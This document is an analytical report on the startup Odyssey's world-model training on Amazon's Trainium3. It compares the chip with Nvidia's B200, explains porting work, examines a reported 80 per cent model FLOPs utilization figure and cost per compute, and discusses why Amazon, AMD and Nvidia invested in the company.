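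Odyssey-2 Max has three times as many parameters as Odyssey-2 Pro and took ten times as much computing to train. Because training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, Max processed perhaps 3.3 times as much data, or somewhat less if longer sequences took some of the extra computing. It scored 58.52 on a benchmark of physical accuracy, compared with 49.67 for Pro. Cameron reads this as evidence that larger models simulate physics better, which gives Odyssey a reason to want many more chips for its next model.

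### Does training a world model need uninterrupted runs?

Amazon says world models need uninterrupted training runs, whereas language models "can be trained in bursts". It offers no evidence for this contrast, and published accounts of language-model training contradict it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a language-model run that lasted three months on 9,600 GPUs, which spent 97 per cent of the time on productive training. ByteDance built software to detect faults and recover from them quickly, which it would not have needed if language models trained just as well in short bursts.

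Training a video model, like training a text model, can resume after a fault if the program has saved its progress, though the interruption wastes time and money. ByteDance trained its video generator on thousands of GPUs over long periods, and its paper *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes occasional failures as inevitable at that scale.

Odyssey's own history also counts against Amazon's claim. Crusoe says that Odyssey added machines temporarily for training as well as for data processing. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max in three stages, first on general video, then on responding to actions, and finally on staying stable over long simulations. A company can pause between stages or use a different number of chips for each. The later stages can be fairly small. *Wonder* (2026), for example, used 32 H200s to train a 14-billion-parameter world model to generate video in a few passes.

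Training on video differs from training on text mainly because video examples are longer. *Arachne* (2026) compared video and text datasets and found that the video examples cluster at the long end, where they take the most computation. Comparing every token with every other takes work that grows with the square of the length, so doubling a clip's tokens quadruples the comparisons. If one group of chips gets the longer clips, the others finish early and wait.

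*AdaptiveLoad* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced this waiting by accounting for the computation that comparisons require when dividing up the clips. This cut the imbalance between chips from 39 to 18.9 per cent and, together with a faster low-level routine, increased training speed by 27 per cent.

Long training examples also need more memory than one chip has. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), an interactive world model, was trained on sequences of up to 360,000 tokens, each split across eight GPUs. The GPUs had to exchange data every time the model compared tokens, so the speed of the links between them affected training speed. Odyssey also trains on unusually long sequences, so it needs chips with plenty of memory and fast connections to one another.

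## Trainium3 and the work of moving a model to it

Trainium3 is the newest of Amazon's Trainium accelerators that customers can rent. It went on sale in December 2025, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), six months before the Odyssey deal. Moving a model to it from an Nvidia GPU takes work, because the low-level software that makes a model fast on one chip does not work on the other.

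### The design of the chip

A Trainium3 chip contains eight *NeuronCores* that work in parallel. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for engineers who program the chip directly, describes four main calculating units, or *engines*, in each core:

- The Tensor Engine multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a transformer.
- The Vector Engine handles calculations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as an average.
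- The Scalar Engine handles calculations in which each result depends on one input, such as applying a function to every number in a grid.
- The GpSimd Engine runs custom operations that don't suit the other three.

The Tensor Engine is a grid of 128 × 128 small processing units. With 8-bit numbers, each unit performs four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second. One engine therefore delivers

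128 × 128 × 8 × 2.4 billion ≈ 315 trillion operations a second,

and the eight on a chip deliver about 2,517 trillion. The Vector Engine manages only 1.2 trillion on 32-bit numbers, so a badly placed operation can leave the Tensor Engine waiting. Comparing tokens, for example, involves multiplying grids and then applying an exponential function to every result. Amazon gave the Vector Engine a new instruction that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the existing instruction on the Scalar Engine.

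Each core has 32 MiB of fast working memory and another 2 MiB for the results of multiplications. The main memory, outside the cores, holds 144 GiB (about 155 GB), and the chip can read 4.9 trillion bytes a second from it, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*.

The Tensor Engine can use data faster than main memory can supply it. In one instruction it can multiply a 128 × 512 grid by a 512 × 512 grid, which takes about 0.2 microseconds. Reading just the larger grid from main memory takes a core about 0.4 microseconds, assuming the eight cores share the memory equally. A program that fetched new data for every multiplication would leave the engine idle more than half the time. To avoid this, the software has to keep data in the working memory and reuse it.

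### Comparison with Nvidia's B200

Odyssey was using Nvidia's B200 when it announced the deal. The table compares the B200 with Trainium3 on peak speed (in trillions of operations a second), memory, and the speed of links to other chips.

| | Trainium3 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 671 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2,517 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2,517 | 9,000 |
| Main memory | 155 GB | 180 GB |
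| Memory speed | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 2.56 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

The Trainium3 figures are from AWS's specifications of 2 December 2025. The B200 figures are Nvidia's 2024 specifications for eight-chip servers, divided by eight. Neither column includes the extra speed that both companies advertise for grids of numbers containing many zeros. AWS's programming guide gives slightly lower Trainium3 figures for memory speed (4.7 TB/s) and 16-bit arithmetic (about 632 trillion operations per second).

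Trainium3 is slower than the B200 at every number format, so its appeal depends on price. If Odyssey could use the same share of each chip's peak speed, Trainium3 would be the better buy for 8-bit arithmetic at less than 56 per cent of the B200's hourly price, and for 16-bit arithmetic at less than 30 per cent.

An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit number but can represent far fewer values. To compensate, Trainium3 uses a standard format called MXFP8, in which each group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. A group of tiny numbers and a group of large ones can each have a scale that suits them, which preserves more detail than using one scale for a whole grid of numbers.

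Trainium3 has twice the 8-bit speed of Trainium2, but its 16-bit speed is almost the same, at 671 trillion operations a second compared with 667 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* points out that developers still widely use the 16-bit format BF16 for training. A company that trains this way gets little extra arithmetic speed from Trainium3 unless it converts much of the work to 8 bits.

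The number format could make a large difference to live video. For Runway's talking-character model, one Trainium3 at its theoretical peak would do the parameter arithmetic for four frames in 137 milliseconds with 8-bit numbers and 514 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers. Only the 8-bit time fits within the 167 milliseconds available. Real software never sustains the peak for a whole step, so Runway would probably need several chips per user with either format, but far more with 16-bit numbers.

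Trainium3's balance point for 8-bit numbers is about 514 operations per byte (2,517 ÷ 4.9), a little below the H100's, so arithmetic would be the main limit for Runway's model on Trainium3 too.

### Connecting 144 chips

AWS rents Trainium3 in groups called *UltraServers*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two versions, one with 64 chips and one with 144. The larger version has 36 servers with four chips each. Together they can perform about 362,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and have about 22 TB of main memory.

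Switches connect every chip in an UltraServer to all the others. AWS's previous design connected the chips in a grid, where data for a distant chip had to pass through other chips. The switches help when all the chips need to exchange data at once, as they may when a developer splits a long video across them.

Nvidia links 72 GPUs in its GB200 system, which Odyssey had already used at Crusoe. At the speeds in the table, 72 B200s would perform 324,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's 144 Trainium3 chips would perform slightly more because, although each chip is slower, Amazon connects twice as many.

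A 14-billion-parameter model like Odyssey-3 can fit in the memory of far fewer than 144 chips. In 16-bit form its parameters take 28 GB, well within the memory of one chip. Training takes more memory because the computer also stores corrections to each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 224 GB for this model, so it would need at least two chips before counting the memory needed for video. Developers use many more chips mainly to finish training sooner and to handle longer sequences.

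### Trainium4 and Trainium3SR

AWS expects the first UltraServers with its next-generation chip, Trainium4, to enter service in the second half of 2027, Haranas reported from the company's December 2026 conference. Trainium4 should have ten times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of Trainium3, five times the memory speed and twice the memory. That works out at about 25,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 24.5 TB/s and 288 GiB.

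To benefit from the tenfold increase, Odyssey would have to run much of its model in 4-bit arithmetic without spoiling the video. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, so rounding errors are a serious problem. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) presents a more efficient encoding, built into the chip, that reaches 98 per cent of the theoretical limit on precision. Trainium4 will also compete with newer hardware than the B200, since AWS began renting out Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems on the day of the announcement.

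AWS has also released Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that has very fast built-in memory. The second chip handles the stage in which a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the second chip. A video model would probably gain less, because arithmetic is usually its main limit, though the fast memory might still help maintain the cache. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, so few customers can use it yet.

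### How developers move a model from Nvidia to Trainium

Most AI developers write their models with PyTorch, an open-source library. The code describes operations such as multiplying two grids of numbers, mostly without specifying how a chip should carry them out. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch runs each operation with a *kernel*, a low-level routine written for Nvidia's CUDA software. CUDA kernels do not run on Trainium, so Amazon provides its own software, Neuron.

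Moving a model to another kind of chip is known as *porting*. For Trainium it involves roughly six steps:

1. Load the model through PyTorch and Neuron, and remove any code that works only on Nvidia's chips.
2. Find the operations that Neuron does not support or runs slowly.
3. Rewrite those operations with the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which lets engineers control the chip's engines and memory directly.
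4. Split the model and its data across several chips.
5. Check that the new version gives the same results as the old one.
6. Measure where the time goes, and improve the slowest parts.

Engineers go back and forth between these steps. A faster routine might introduce an error, for example, or a new way of splitting the model might make a different operation the slowest.

Loading the model can fail if its code calls a CUDA kernel by name, as fast transformer code often does. Grids that change size can also cause trouble. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, can produce faster code if it knows the size of every grid in advance. If a video is longer than expected, the software may have to compile again. Trainium3's hardware can handle changing sizes, but developers also need software that uses this ability well.

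Some of the software for Trainium3 was unfinished when the chip arrived. Poolside, a startup that makes coding models, described Trainium's native PyTorch support as "upcoming" in its endorsement for AWS. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* found that developers would initially be able to use the chip's cores only singly or in pairs. That suits expert engineers who want close control, but they have to coordinate more separate units than if the software presented the whole chip as one.

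A developer can get a model working on Trainium3 quite quickly. Hugging Face had a Trainium3 machine for a month and spent most of that time testing models from its site and getting more of them to work. With five days left, one of its engineers tried LTX-2.5, a video generator. By the end, half of the machine could make a 10-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds (Corvoysier, 2026, *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*). That is a good result for five days, but live video needs more than twice that speed, and LTX-2.5 does not have to respond to users partway through a clip.

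Engineers use NKI to make a working model fast. The 8-bit multiplication on the Tensor Engine shows the detail involved. The engine processes numbers in packs of four, and the numbers in each pack come from positions 128 apart in the original grid. Before multiplying, the program has to put them next to each other, an order that code for an Nvidia GPU would not use. The Vector Engine can convert 16-bit numbers into the 8-bit format, but it does not reorder them. An engineer must therefore have the previous operation write its results in the right order, or spend extra time rearranging them.

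NKI also doesn't yet let engineers control four of the chip's hardware features, according to AWS's guide. One of these prioritises some data transfers over others, which would be useful when the cores are calculating and exchanging results at the same time.

Splitting a model across chips can cancel the gains from faster kernels. If each chip holds part of every layer, the chips must combine their results many times per frame, which slowed Runway's model even after tuning. The best split for eight GPUs may work poorly on an UltraServer with 144 slower chips.

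To check the moved model, engineers need to give the old and new versions the same starting noise and compare the numbers after each layer. Comparing only the final pictures isn't enough, because two chips can generate different noise from the same settings, so the pictures may differ even if the move was done correctly. Small differences in the numbers are normal because the chips round and add in different ways. Trainium3 can also round at random, which sometimes helps training but makes comparisons harder, so engineers would normally turn this off for the test.

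A world model also needs long tests, because a rounding error too small to see in the first second might build up and distort the scene after several minutes. Running both versions that long with the same actions would help reveal such problems. But the videos may gradually diverge without either being wrong, so the developer has to judge whether the new version is worse.

For the final tuning, AWS offers Neuron Explorer, a program that records what each part of the chip is doing. *AWS re:Invent 2025* describes an AWS session that demonstrated the program alongside NKI and Optimum Neuron, a tool for running Hugging Face's models on Trainium.

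After porting the training software, the developer still has to build and tune the serving software, including the cache and the decoder for live sessions. Some kernels may suit both, because training and serving share the model's basic operations.

### What Odyssey would lose by leaving AWS

Much of the work would still be useful if Odyssey moved from Trainium to another chip.

| Work | Use on another chip |
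|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Fully reusable, perhaps after converting the number format |
| PyTorch code for the model | Mostly reusable |
| Tests of the model's output | Mostly reusable |
| Plan for splitting the model | Partly reusable, depending on the new chips' memory and links |
| NKI kernels | Not directly reusable |
| Fine tuning | Mostly lost, apart from what the engineers learned |

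The trained model is the most valuable item and also the easiest to move. Odyssey would not have to retrain Odyssey-3 to run it on Nvidia's GPUs. It would mainly lose the time its engineers had spent on NKI kernels and tuning. That could be months of work for a few specialists, which is a lot for such a small company.

Amazon has said it will publish the source code of the NKI compiler and many of its ready-made kernels, according to SemiAnalysis. Outside engineers could then find faults and make improvements without waiting for Amazon. The kernels would still not be portable, because they contain instructions specific to Trainium's engines and memory.

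Odyssey can avoid a sudden move by keeping its Nvidia software up to date. It has a reason to do so, since it said it would use Trainium "in addition to other chips". But it would then have to maintain two sets of low-level code, and each time its researchers change the model's design, engineers may have to write and test new kernels for both kinds of chip.

Odyssey's engineers seem able to do this work. Ron Diamant told Amazon that they had optimised a world model for Trainium with little help from his company: "They just went ahead and did it." Amazon also says startups can get high performance from the chip without extensive custom work. Neither company has said how many people worked on Odyssey's port or how long it took, so it's hard to tell whether the job was easy or the engineers were unusually good.

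### Does Odyssey "run on" Trainium?

The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* stated in June 2026 that Odyssey "runs on Amazon's Trainium chips". That could mean Odyssey had run some work on the chips, trained its main models on them, or used them to serve customers. The evidence for each was very different, and it had changed by December.

| Meaning | 17 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
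|---|---|---|
| Has run some work on Trainium | Yes | Yes |
| Trains its main models on Trainium | No public evidence | Yes, for Odyssey-3 |
| Serves users on Trainium | No public evidence; its tools ran on Nvidia chips | Unknown |

Amazon's article supports the weakest meaning. It reported on the day of the announcement that Odyssey had "recently" reached 80 per cent utilization on Trainium3, so Odyssey must have had access to the chip before the deal became public. The article discusses training but does not identify the model or give the length of the run, so Odyssey could have obtained the result in a short test or while training a model it planned to release.

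The press release says only that Odyssey "will also use" Trainium, which is consistent with the company having tested the chip and planning to do more with it. It doesn't say whether Odyssey will use it for training, serving or both. In the release, Diamant mentions enormous amounts of computing, which training requires, and tight limits on response time, which matter mainly for serving.

The Decoder cites the Financial Times. The Irish Times version of that report said Odyssey planned to use Amazon's chips, but The Decoder's short summary seems to have presented this plan as current use. The summary was accurate only in the sense that Odyssey had already run something on Trainium.

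### Odyssey-3

Odyssey released Odyssey-3 on 8 October 2026 as a research preview for developers. Popa (2026) reports in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* that the company drove a car on roads in India after training the driving software on about 20 hours of data. Robot arms needed tens of hours of demonstrations. Flexion, which makes software for humanoid robots, had already built controls on top of the model. Odyssey also reported a leading score of 66.1 on a test in which models continue videos of physics experiments, though it counted only the best of eight attempts at each task.

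The evidence about hardware comes from the AWS conference two months later. 송 reports that Odyssey used Trainium3 to train Odyssey-3. This is much stronger evidence than the June result, because Odyssey-3 is the company's main model and robotics companies have licensed it. It is unclear whether Odyssey did all the training on Trainium3. The company trained Odyssey-2 Max in three stages, and if it did the same with Odyssey-3, it could have used Nvidia's chips for one or two of them.

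Odyssey and AWS also said that performance per dollar had improved 3.5 times, but no baseline is given for that figure. An improvement over Nvidia's GPUs would be a strong reason to choose Trainium, whereas an improvement over Odyssey's own first attempt on Trainium would mostly show that the tuning had worked.

Odyssey may serve Odyssey-3 on either Trainium or Nvidia chips. Trainium can generate live video, since Amazon says that Decart, another startup, already uses it for that. But Odyssey had working software for serving its earlier models on Nvidia chips, and adapting it may have been quicker for the October release.

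The published costs don't show whether the lamp demonstration ran on Amazon or Nvidia chips. Cameron estimated that the demonstration cost about 20 cents in inference, which would pay for three to six minutes at the $2 to $4 an hour that Odyssey quoted in June for its earlier models. That is a plausible length for the task, but an hour on one accelerator from either company could cost $2 to $4.

Serving models will matter more to Odyssey's choice of chips if robots become its main market. Cameron expects a robot's model to run in the cloud and send instructions over the internet, so each robot would need computing power whenever it was active. He also plans to use large models to train smaller ones, so Odyssey could train a large model on Trainium3 and serve a smaller version on whichever chip proved cheapest.

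## What the 80% utilization figure means

Amazon reported in June 2026 that Odyssey had reached 80 per cent *model FLOPs utilization* (MFU) on Trainium3. MFU is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the arithmetic a model needs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs) such as multiplication and addition. Amazon compared the result with 40 to 50 per cent for well-optimised work and concluded that Odyssey gets nearly twice the useful computing per dollar. An MFU of 80 per cent is very high if Odyssey sustained it during normal training. But MFU doesn't account for a chip's price or peak speed, so the comparison alone doesn't establish how much useful computing Odyssey gets per dollar.

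### How to calculate MFU

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak operations per second.

Developers measure the tokens per second, take the peak from the chip's specifications, and calculate the operations per token from the model's design. For training, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts them as

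6N + 12 × L × D × S,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the part of each layer that compares tokens, and S is the number of tokens in a training example. The 6 consists of one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, plus about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Inference needs only the prediction, so the count falls to 2N + 4 × L × D × S.

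The second term covers the comparisons between tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves it out because it came to only about 2 per cent of the arithmetic in that language model. That share can be much larger for video. Suppose a video model has 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide, and trains on sequences of 100,000 tokens. Training then takes 84 billion operations per token for the parameters and 246 billion for the comparisons.

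An autoregressive model compares each token mainly with earlier ones, so it needs only about half of those comparisons, or 123 billion operations. If its developer counted all 246 billion, a true MFU of 50 per cent would be calculated as 80 per cent. There is no public evidence that Odyssey did this, but neither company has published its operation count.

Developers also have to decide which networks to include in the calculation. *Innata-0* (2026) reports an MFU of 25.3 per cent for the transformer alone in a video world model, and 31.0 per cent when the separate network that compresses the video during training is included.

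A model can have a high MFU and still be inefficient. For video diffusion models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) adds up the arithmetic of every denoising step. A model that takes eight steps per frame could therefore have the same MFU as one that takes four, while producing half as much video.

### Other measures of utilization

*Hardware FLOPs utilization* (HFU) counts all the arithmetic a chip does, including work it repeats. Training uses intermediate results from the model's prediction to work out how to adjust the model. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and have the chip calculate them again. Repeating the whole prediction adds a third to the arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a world model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 256 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its utilization was 26 per cent excluding the repeated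 work and 33 per cent including it.

If Odyssey's 80 per cent figure were really HFU and its chips repeated every prediction, its MFU would be 60 per cent. If the figure is MFU, measured against the right peak, the chips can't have repeated every prediction, because they would have had to run at 107 per cent of their peak.

"GPU utilization" is a looser term than MFU. It can stay high while MFU falls, because a chip can count as busy while it waits for data from memory.

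Some utilization figures describe a single routine. At AWS's December 2025 conference, Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, showed a routine for the part of a language model that compares tokens. According to the transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the routine reached about 60 per cent utilization of the Tensor Engine on Trainium2 after tuning, and over 90 per cent on Trainium3. Using 8-bit numbers had made one large multiplication twice as fast, and moving data in fewer, larger batches had made the comparisons 13 per cent faster.

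A full training step also includes updating the parameters, loading data and exchanging results between chips. If routines like Gray's ran at 90 per cent utilization and the Tensor Engine did no useful work the rest of the time, those routines would have to take up 89 per cent of the step for overall model FLOPs utilization (MFU) to reach 80 per cent.

Utilization also depends on the period measured. Neuron Explorer displays both MFU and HFU, and AWS's *Summary Viewer* guide explains how engineers can select part of a run to examine. According to an older version of the guide, the tool's run time excludes delays in the host computer and the surrounding software. *Innata-0* uses a stricter method, timing everything from one parameter update to the next. If a chip runs at 80 per cent MFU for one second and then waits 0.15 seconds for data, its MFU over the whole period is about 70 per cent.

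### 80 per cent of which peak?

Trainium3's peak speed depends on the number format, and Amazon's article does not specify which one Odyssey used. The table applies two levels of MFU to AWS's official peaks, in trillions of operations a second.

| | 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 2,517 | 671 |
| At 80% MFU | 2,014 | 537 |
| At 45% MFU | 1,133 | 302 |

With 8-bit numbers, 80 per cent utilization is about 2.0 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second) and 45 per cent is about 1.1. With 16-bit numbers, 80 per cent is about half a petaflop, which is less than half the 8-bit figure at 45 per cent.

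MFU would be distorted if the peak used to calculate it were for a different number format from the one the model ran in. In *Add peak BF16 TFLOPS for AWS Trainium/Inferentia devices*, an AWS engineer posting as rthekini-aws (2026) gave a PyTorch project a 16-bit peak for calculating MFU of 79 trillion operations a second per Trainium3 core, or 632 trillion for the whole chip. If a developer ran a model in 8-bit arithmetic but divided by this 16-bit peak, a reported MFU of 80 per cent would mean 506 trillion operations a second, which is 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

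An MFU of 80 per cent is also easier to reach in 16-bit than in 8-bit. To stay fully busy, Trainium3 needs about 137 operations per byte from memory with 16-bit numbers, compared with 514 with 8-bit. The exponentials that follow each comparison of tokens still need higher precision, as Diamant explained at the 2025 conference. 8-bit therefore speeds up the multiplications but not the exponentials, so the Tensor Engine is idle for more of the time. Trainium3's faster exponential instruction reduces this problem.

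### How unusual is 80 per cent?

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 are mostly much lower than 80 per cent. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) estimates that the video generator Wan 2.1 uses about 46 per cent of a GPU's 16-bit peak during inference, and cites a range of 30 to 63 per cent for large transformers on H100s. Diamant's 2025 presentation included a profile of a Trainium inference run with an MFU of "60 or 70%".

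| Work | Chip | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model | Nvidia B300 | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Training a video world model | Peak speed matches Nvidia's H100 | 25% | *Innata-0* |
| Training a world model | Nvidia GB200 | 26% | *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* |
| Generating video | Nvidia GPU | About 46% | *Video Killed the Energy Budget* |
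| Inference, in a demonstration | Amazon Trainium | 60–70% | *AWS re:Invent 2025* |
| Odyssey's world model | Amazon Trainium3 | 80% | Amazon |

The best-known MFU figure for Google's chips dates from 2022, when Google's language model PaLM reached 46 per cent on TPU v4 chips. The PaLM paper helped make MFU a common measure.

These teams counted operations and time in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. The Beam figure, for example, would fall to 18 per cent if it included slow periods after restarts. But all three training results are well below 40 per cent, so Amazon does not seem to have chosen an unusually weak baseline.

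High utilization is somewhat easier to reach with video because its many tokens make memory speed less of a limit. Developers still have to keep data arriving on time and prevent chips from waiting for each other.

Amazon's software made 80 per cent utilization harder to reach. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes several weeks of testing Trainium3 for training. Chen and Patel liked it and found it was improving quickly, but they ran into bugs and judged the software far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Odyssey had reported its 80 per cent figure four months earlier. If its engineers reached that figure with as little help as Diamant says, they are very good, and an average customer should probably expect a lower one.

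Diamant also told Amazon that Trainium can sustain 80 per cent utilization over long runs without overheating. AWS's guide supports part of this. Trainium3's Tensor Engine is limited to about half its maximum utilization when it starts, to avoid a sudden jump in current, and takes about 1.6 microseconds to reach full speed. If utilization falls below 50 per cent for that long, the limit returns, so a program that keeps the engine busy avoids repeated slow starts. But the chip can still slow down to stay within its power and heat limits, and AWS suggests spreading out heavy work when that happens.

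Several missing details would help outsiders judge Odyssey's result:

- **Model size.** Larger models often give a chip larger multiplications, but developers may have to split them across more chips.
- **Number of chips.** A single server has far less communication to manage than a group of several hundred.
- **Length of the run.** A few minutes would show that the software is fast, but would not test faults, restarts or cooling.
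- **Number format.** The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit changes the speed behind the percentage by a factor of almost four.
- **Type of run.** Amazon does not say whether Odyssey measured a complete training run, one stage of training or a short test.

### Does 80 per cent double the value of a dollar?

The useful computing that a customer gets per dollar is

peak speed × MFU ÷ price.

Amazon's conclusion that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much depends on four assumptions.

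1. **Both percentages measure the same thing.** They need to use the same rules for counting operations and time. Ideally, they would also come from the same company and model. Amazon compares Odyssey with the rest of the industry, and has not published what Odyssey's engineers achieved on Nvidia's chips. If they reached 60 per cent there, moving to Trainium3 raised their MFU by only a third.
2. **The usual MFU is close to 40 per cent.** An MFU of 80 per cent is twice 40 per cent but only 1.6 times 50 per cent. Amazon calls the 40 to 50 per cent range "well-optimized" in one place and the industry average in another.
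3. **The chips have the same peak speed per dollar.** A faster or cheaper chip can make up for a lower MFU.
4. **The operations are equally useful.** An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, so a developer must check that the model learns just as well.

Peak speed per dollar can reverse the result. Suppose a company trains in 16-bit arithmetic and can rent a Trainium3 for $3 an hour or an Nvidia B200 for $4. These prices are only for illustration. In one hour, each dollar buys

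Trainium3: 671 trillion × 0.80 × 3,600 ÷ 3 ≈ 644 quadrillion operations

B200: 2,250 trillion × 0.40 × 3,600 ÷ 4 ≈ 810 quadrillion operations.

The B200 delivers 26 per cent more compute per dollar than Trainium3, even at half the model FLOPs utilization (MFU). With 8-bit arithmetic and the same prices, Trainium3 would deliver 49 per cent more compute per dollar than the B200.

Actual prices may favour Trainium3 more than this example does. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a B200 at about $12.36 an hour in most regions and a Trainium2 at $2.24, for reservations made before its October 2026 price update, but has no price for Trainium3. At that B200 price, a Trainium3 at 80 per cent utilization would do more computation per dollar than a B200 at 40 per cent, even in 16-bit arithmetic, as long as it cost less than $7.37 an hour. That is more than three times the Trainium2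 price. However, Odyssey may have been able to rent B200s more cheaply elsewhere.

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives estimates of total cost per chip-hour: $1.05 for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, a newer Nvidia chip than the B200. Tom's Hardware puts the newer chip's peak at about 5,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit and 2,500 trillion in 16-bit. Combining these figures gives Trainium3's useful computing per dollar, at 80 per cent MFU, as a multiple of the GB300's:

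| Number format | GB300 at 40% MFU | GB300 at 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 | 0.9 |

These figures roughly support Amazon's "nearly twice" claim for 8-bit training. For 16-bit training, Trainium3 has a small advantage at best. Odyssey's savings would also depend on what AWS charges it, which may be well above $1.05.

The $1.05 and $2.31 come from a SemiAnalysis test of language-model inference. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed real coding sessions on several accelerators and found that Trainium3 gave more performance per dollar than all of them except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments. EconoTimes puts Trainium3's advantage over Nvidia's GB300 at up to 2.28 times, using 4-bit numbers. At peak performance, however, Trainium3 took 4.5 seconds to begin its output, compared with 1.8 seconds for Nvidia's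 system.

The benchmark is outside evidence that Trainium3 can be good value. Trainium3 performed 4 per cent better than the GB300, which cost 2.2 times as much per hour, and multiplying 1.04 by 2.2 gives almost exactly the reported 2.28. Trainium3 must also have used a larger share of its hardware's capacity, because the GB300 has about twice Trainium3's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Chen and colleagues credit Trainium3's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do.

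## Why Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all invested

Amazon bought shares in Odyssey in the June 2026 round, and so did AMD, which sells competing accelerators. Cheap computing on Trainium would explain why Odyssey wanted to buy from Amazon, but not why either company invested. Nvidia already owned shares because its venture arm, NVentures, had invested in February 2026. Accounts differ on whether it invested again in June.

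### Did Nvidia take part in the June round?

Odyssey has never published a complete list of the investors. One of the partial lists is in Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*, a post by the firm that first invested in Odyssey.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Nvidia's part in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Odyssey's announcement | 8 June | Named as an investor |
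| Odyssey's press release | 17 June | Not named, but the list ends with "and others" |
| The Next Web | 17 June | Absent |
| Financial Times | June | Its investment arm took part |
| Air Street Press | June | Not named, but the list ends with "and others" |
| Latham & Watkins | 26 August | Not named, but the list ends with "and others" |
| Cameron's podcast interview | After the round | "we welcomed NVIDIA" |

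Nvidia's absence from the press release is weak evidence that it did not invest in the round. The release lists existing shareholders separately from new investors but omits Nvidia from both lists, although Odyssey had announced NVentures' investment only four months earlier. The release also omits Samsung Next, the other February investor. Because the list of existing shareholders is incomplete, The Next Web overstated the evidence when it concluded that Nvidia was "nowhere in the Series B".

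The Financial Times report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have mixed old and new investors. The version in The Irish Times lists Jeff Dean and the investor Elad Gil as participants, but Odyssey's release describes both as existing shareholders. They may have invested again, but if the report did mix the two groups, Nvidia could be on the list because of the February deal. The Decoder also named Nvidia, but it was summarising the Financial Times.

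In the early announcement, Cameron named Nvidia and Axiom as investors in a $325 million round. The press release names neither firm and gives the total as $310 million. One or both firms may have withdrawn, taking $15 million with them. Or Odyssey may have first counted money from the February investment, whose size it has not disclosed, and later left it out. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

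Nvidia probably took part in the June round. The best evidence is Cameron's interview with Masters of Scale after the round, because he knows who bought shares. He said that "in this fundraise" Odyssey had welcomed AMD and Amazon as investors, "and we welcomed NVIDIA". The wording is loose, and he may have been thinking of the February and June investments as one effort. Nvidia was certainly a shareholder by June, but the size of its stake is unknown.

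### What a chip company gains from owning shares

A venture fund such as Natural Capital buys shares hoping to sell them for more. A *strategic investor* wants that too, but expects the investment to help its own business as well. It might gain a customer, learn how a new kind of model uses its chips, or get to know a company it may later want to buy.

Amazon wanted to extend Trainium's reach, according to the Financial Times. Odyssey can also teach the chip's designers something, even if it spends little, because its model is unusual. In Amazon's June article, Ron Diamant explained that his team studies many kinds of AI model, including world models, to work out which basic operations they need, and then builds general instructions for those operations into the chip. InvestGame reported that Odyssey would work on this with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit.

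There is no public evidence that Odyssey has ever used an AMD chip, so AMD had no known business with it to protect. But AMD may hope that Odyssey will become a customer. A week before Odyssey's announcement, AMD co-led a $350 million round in TensorWave, a cloud company that runs entirely on AMD accelerators and had installed about 8,000 of them in one cluster. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival*, describes this as AMD paying to build up a buyer for its own chips.

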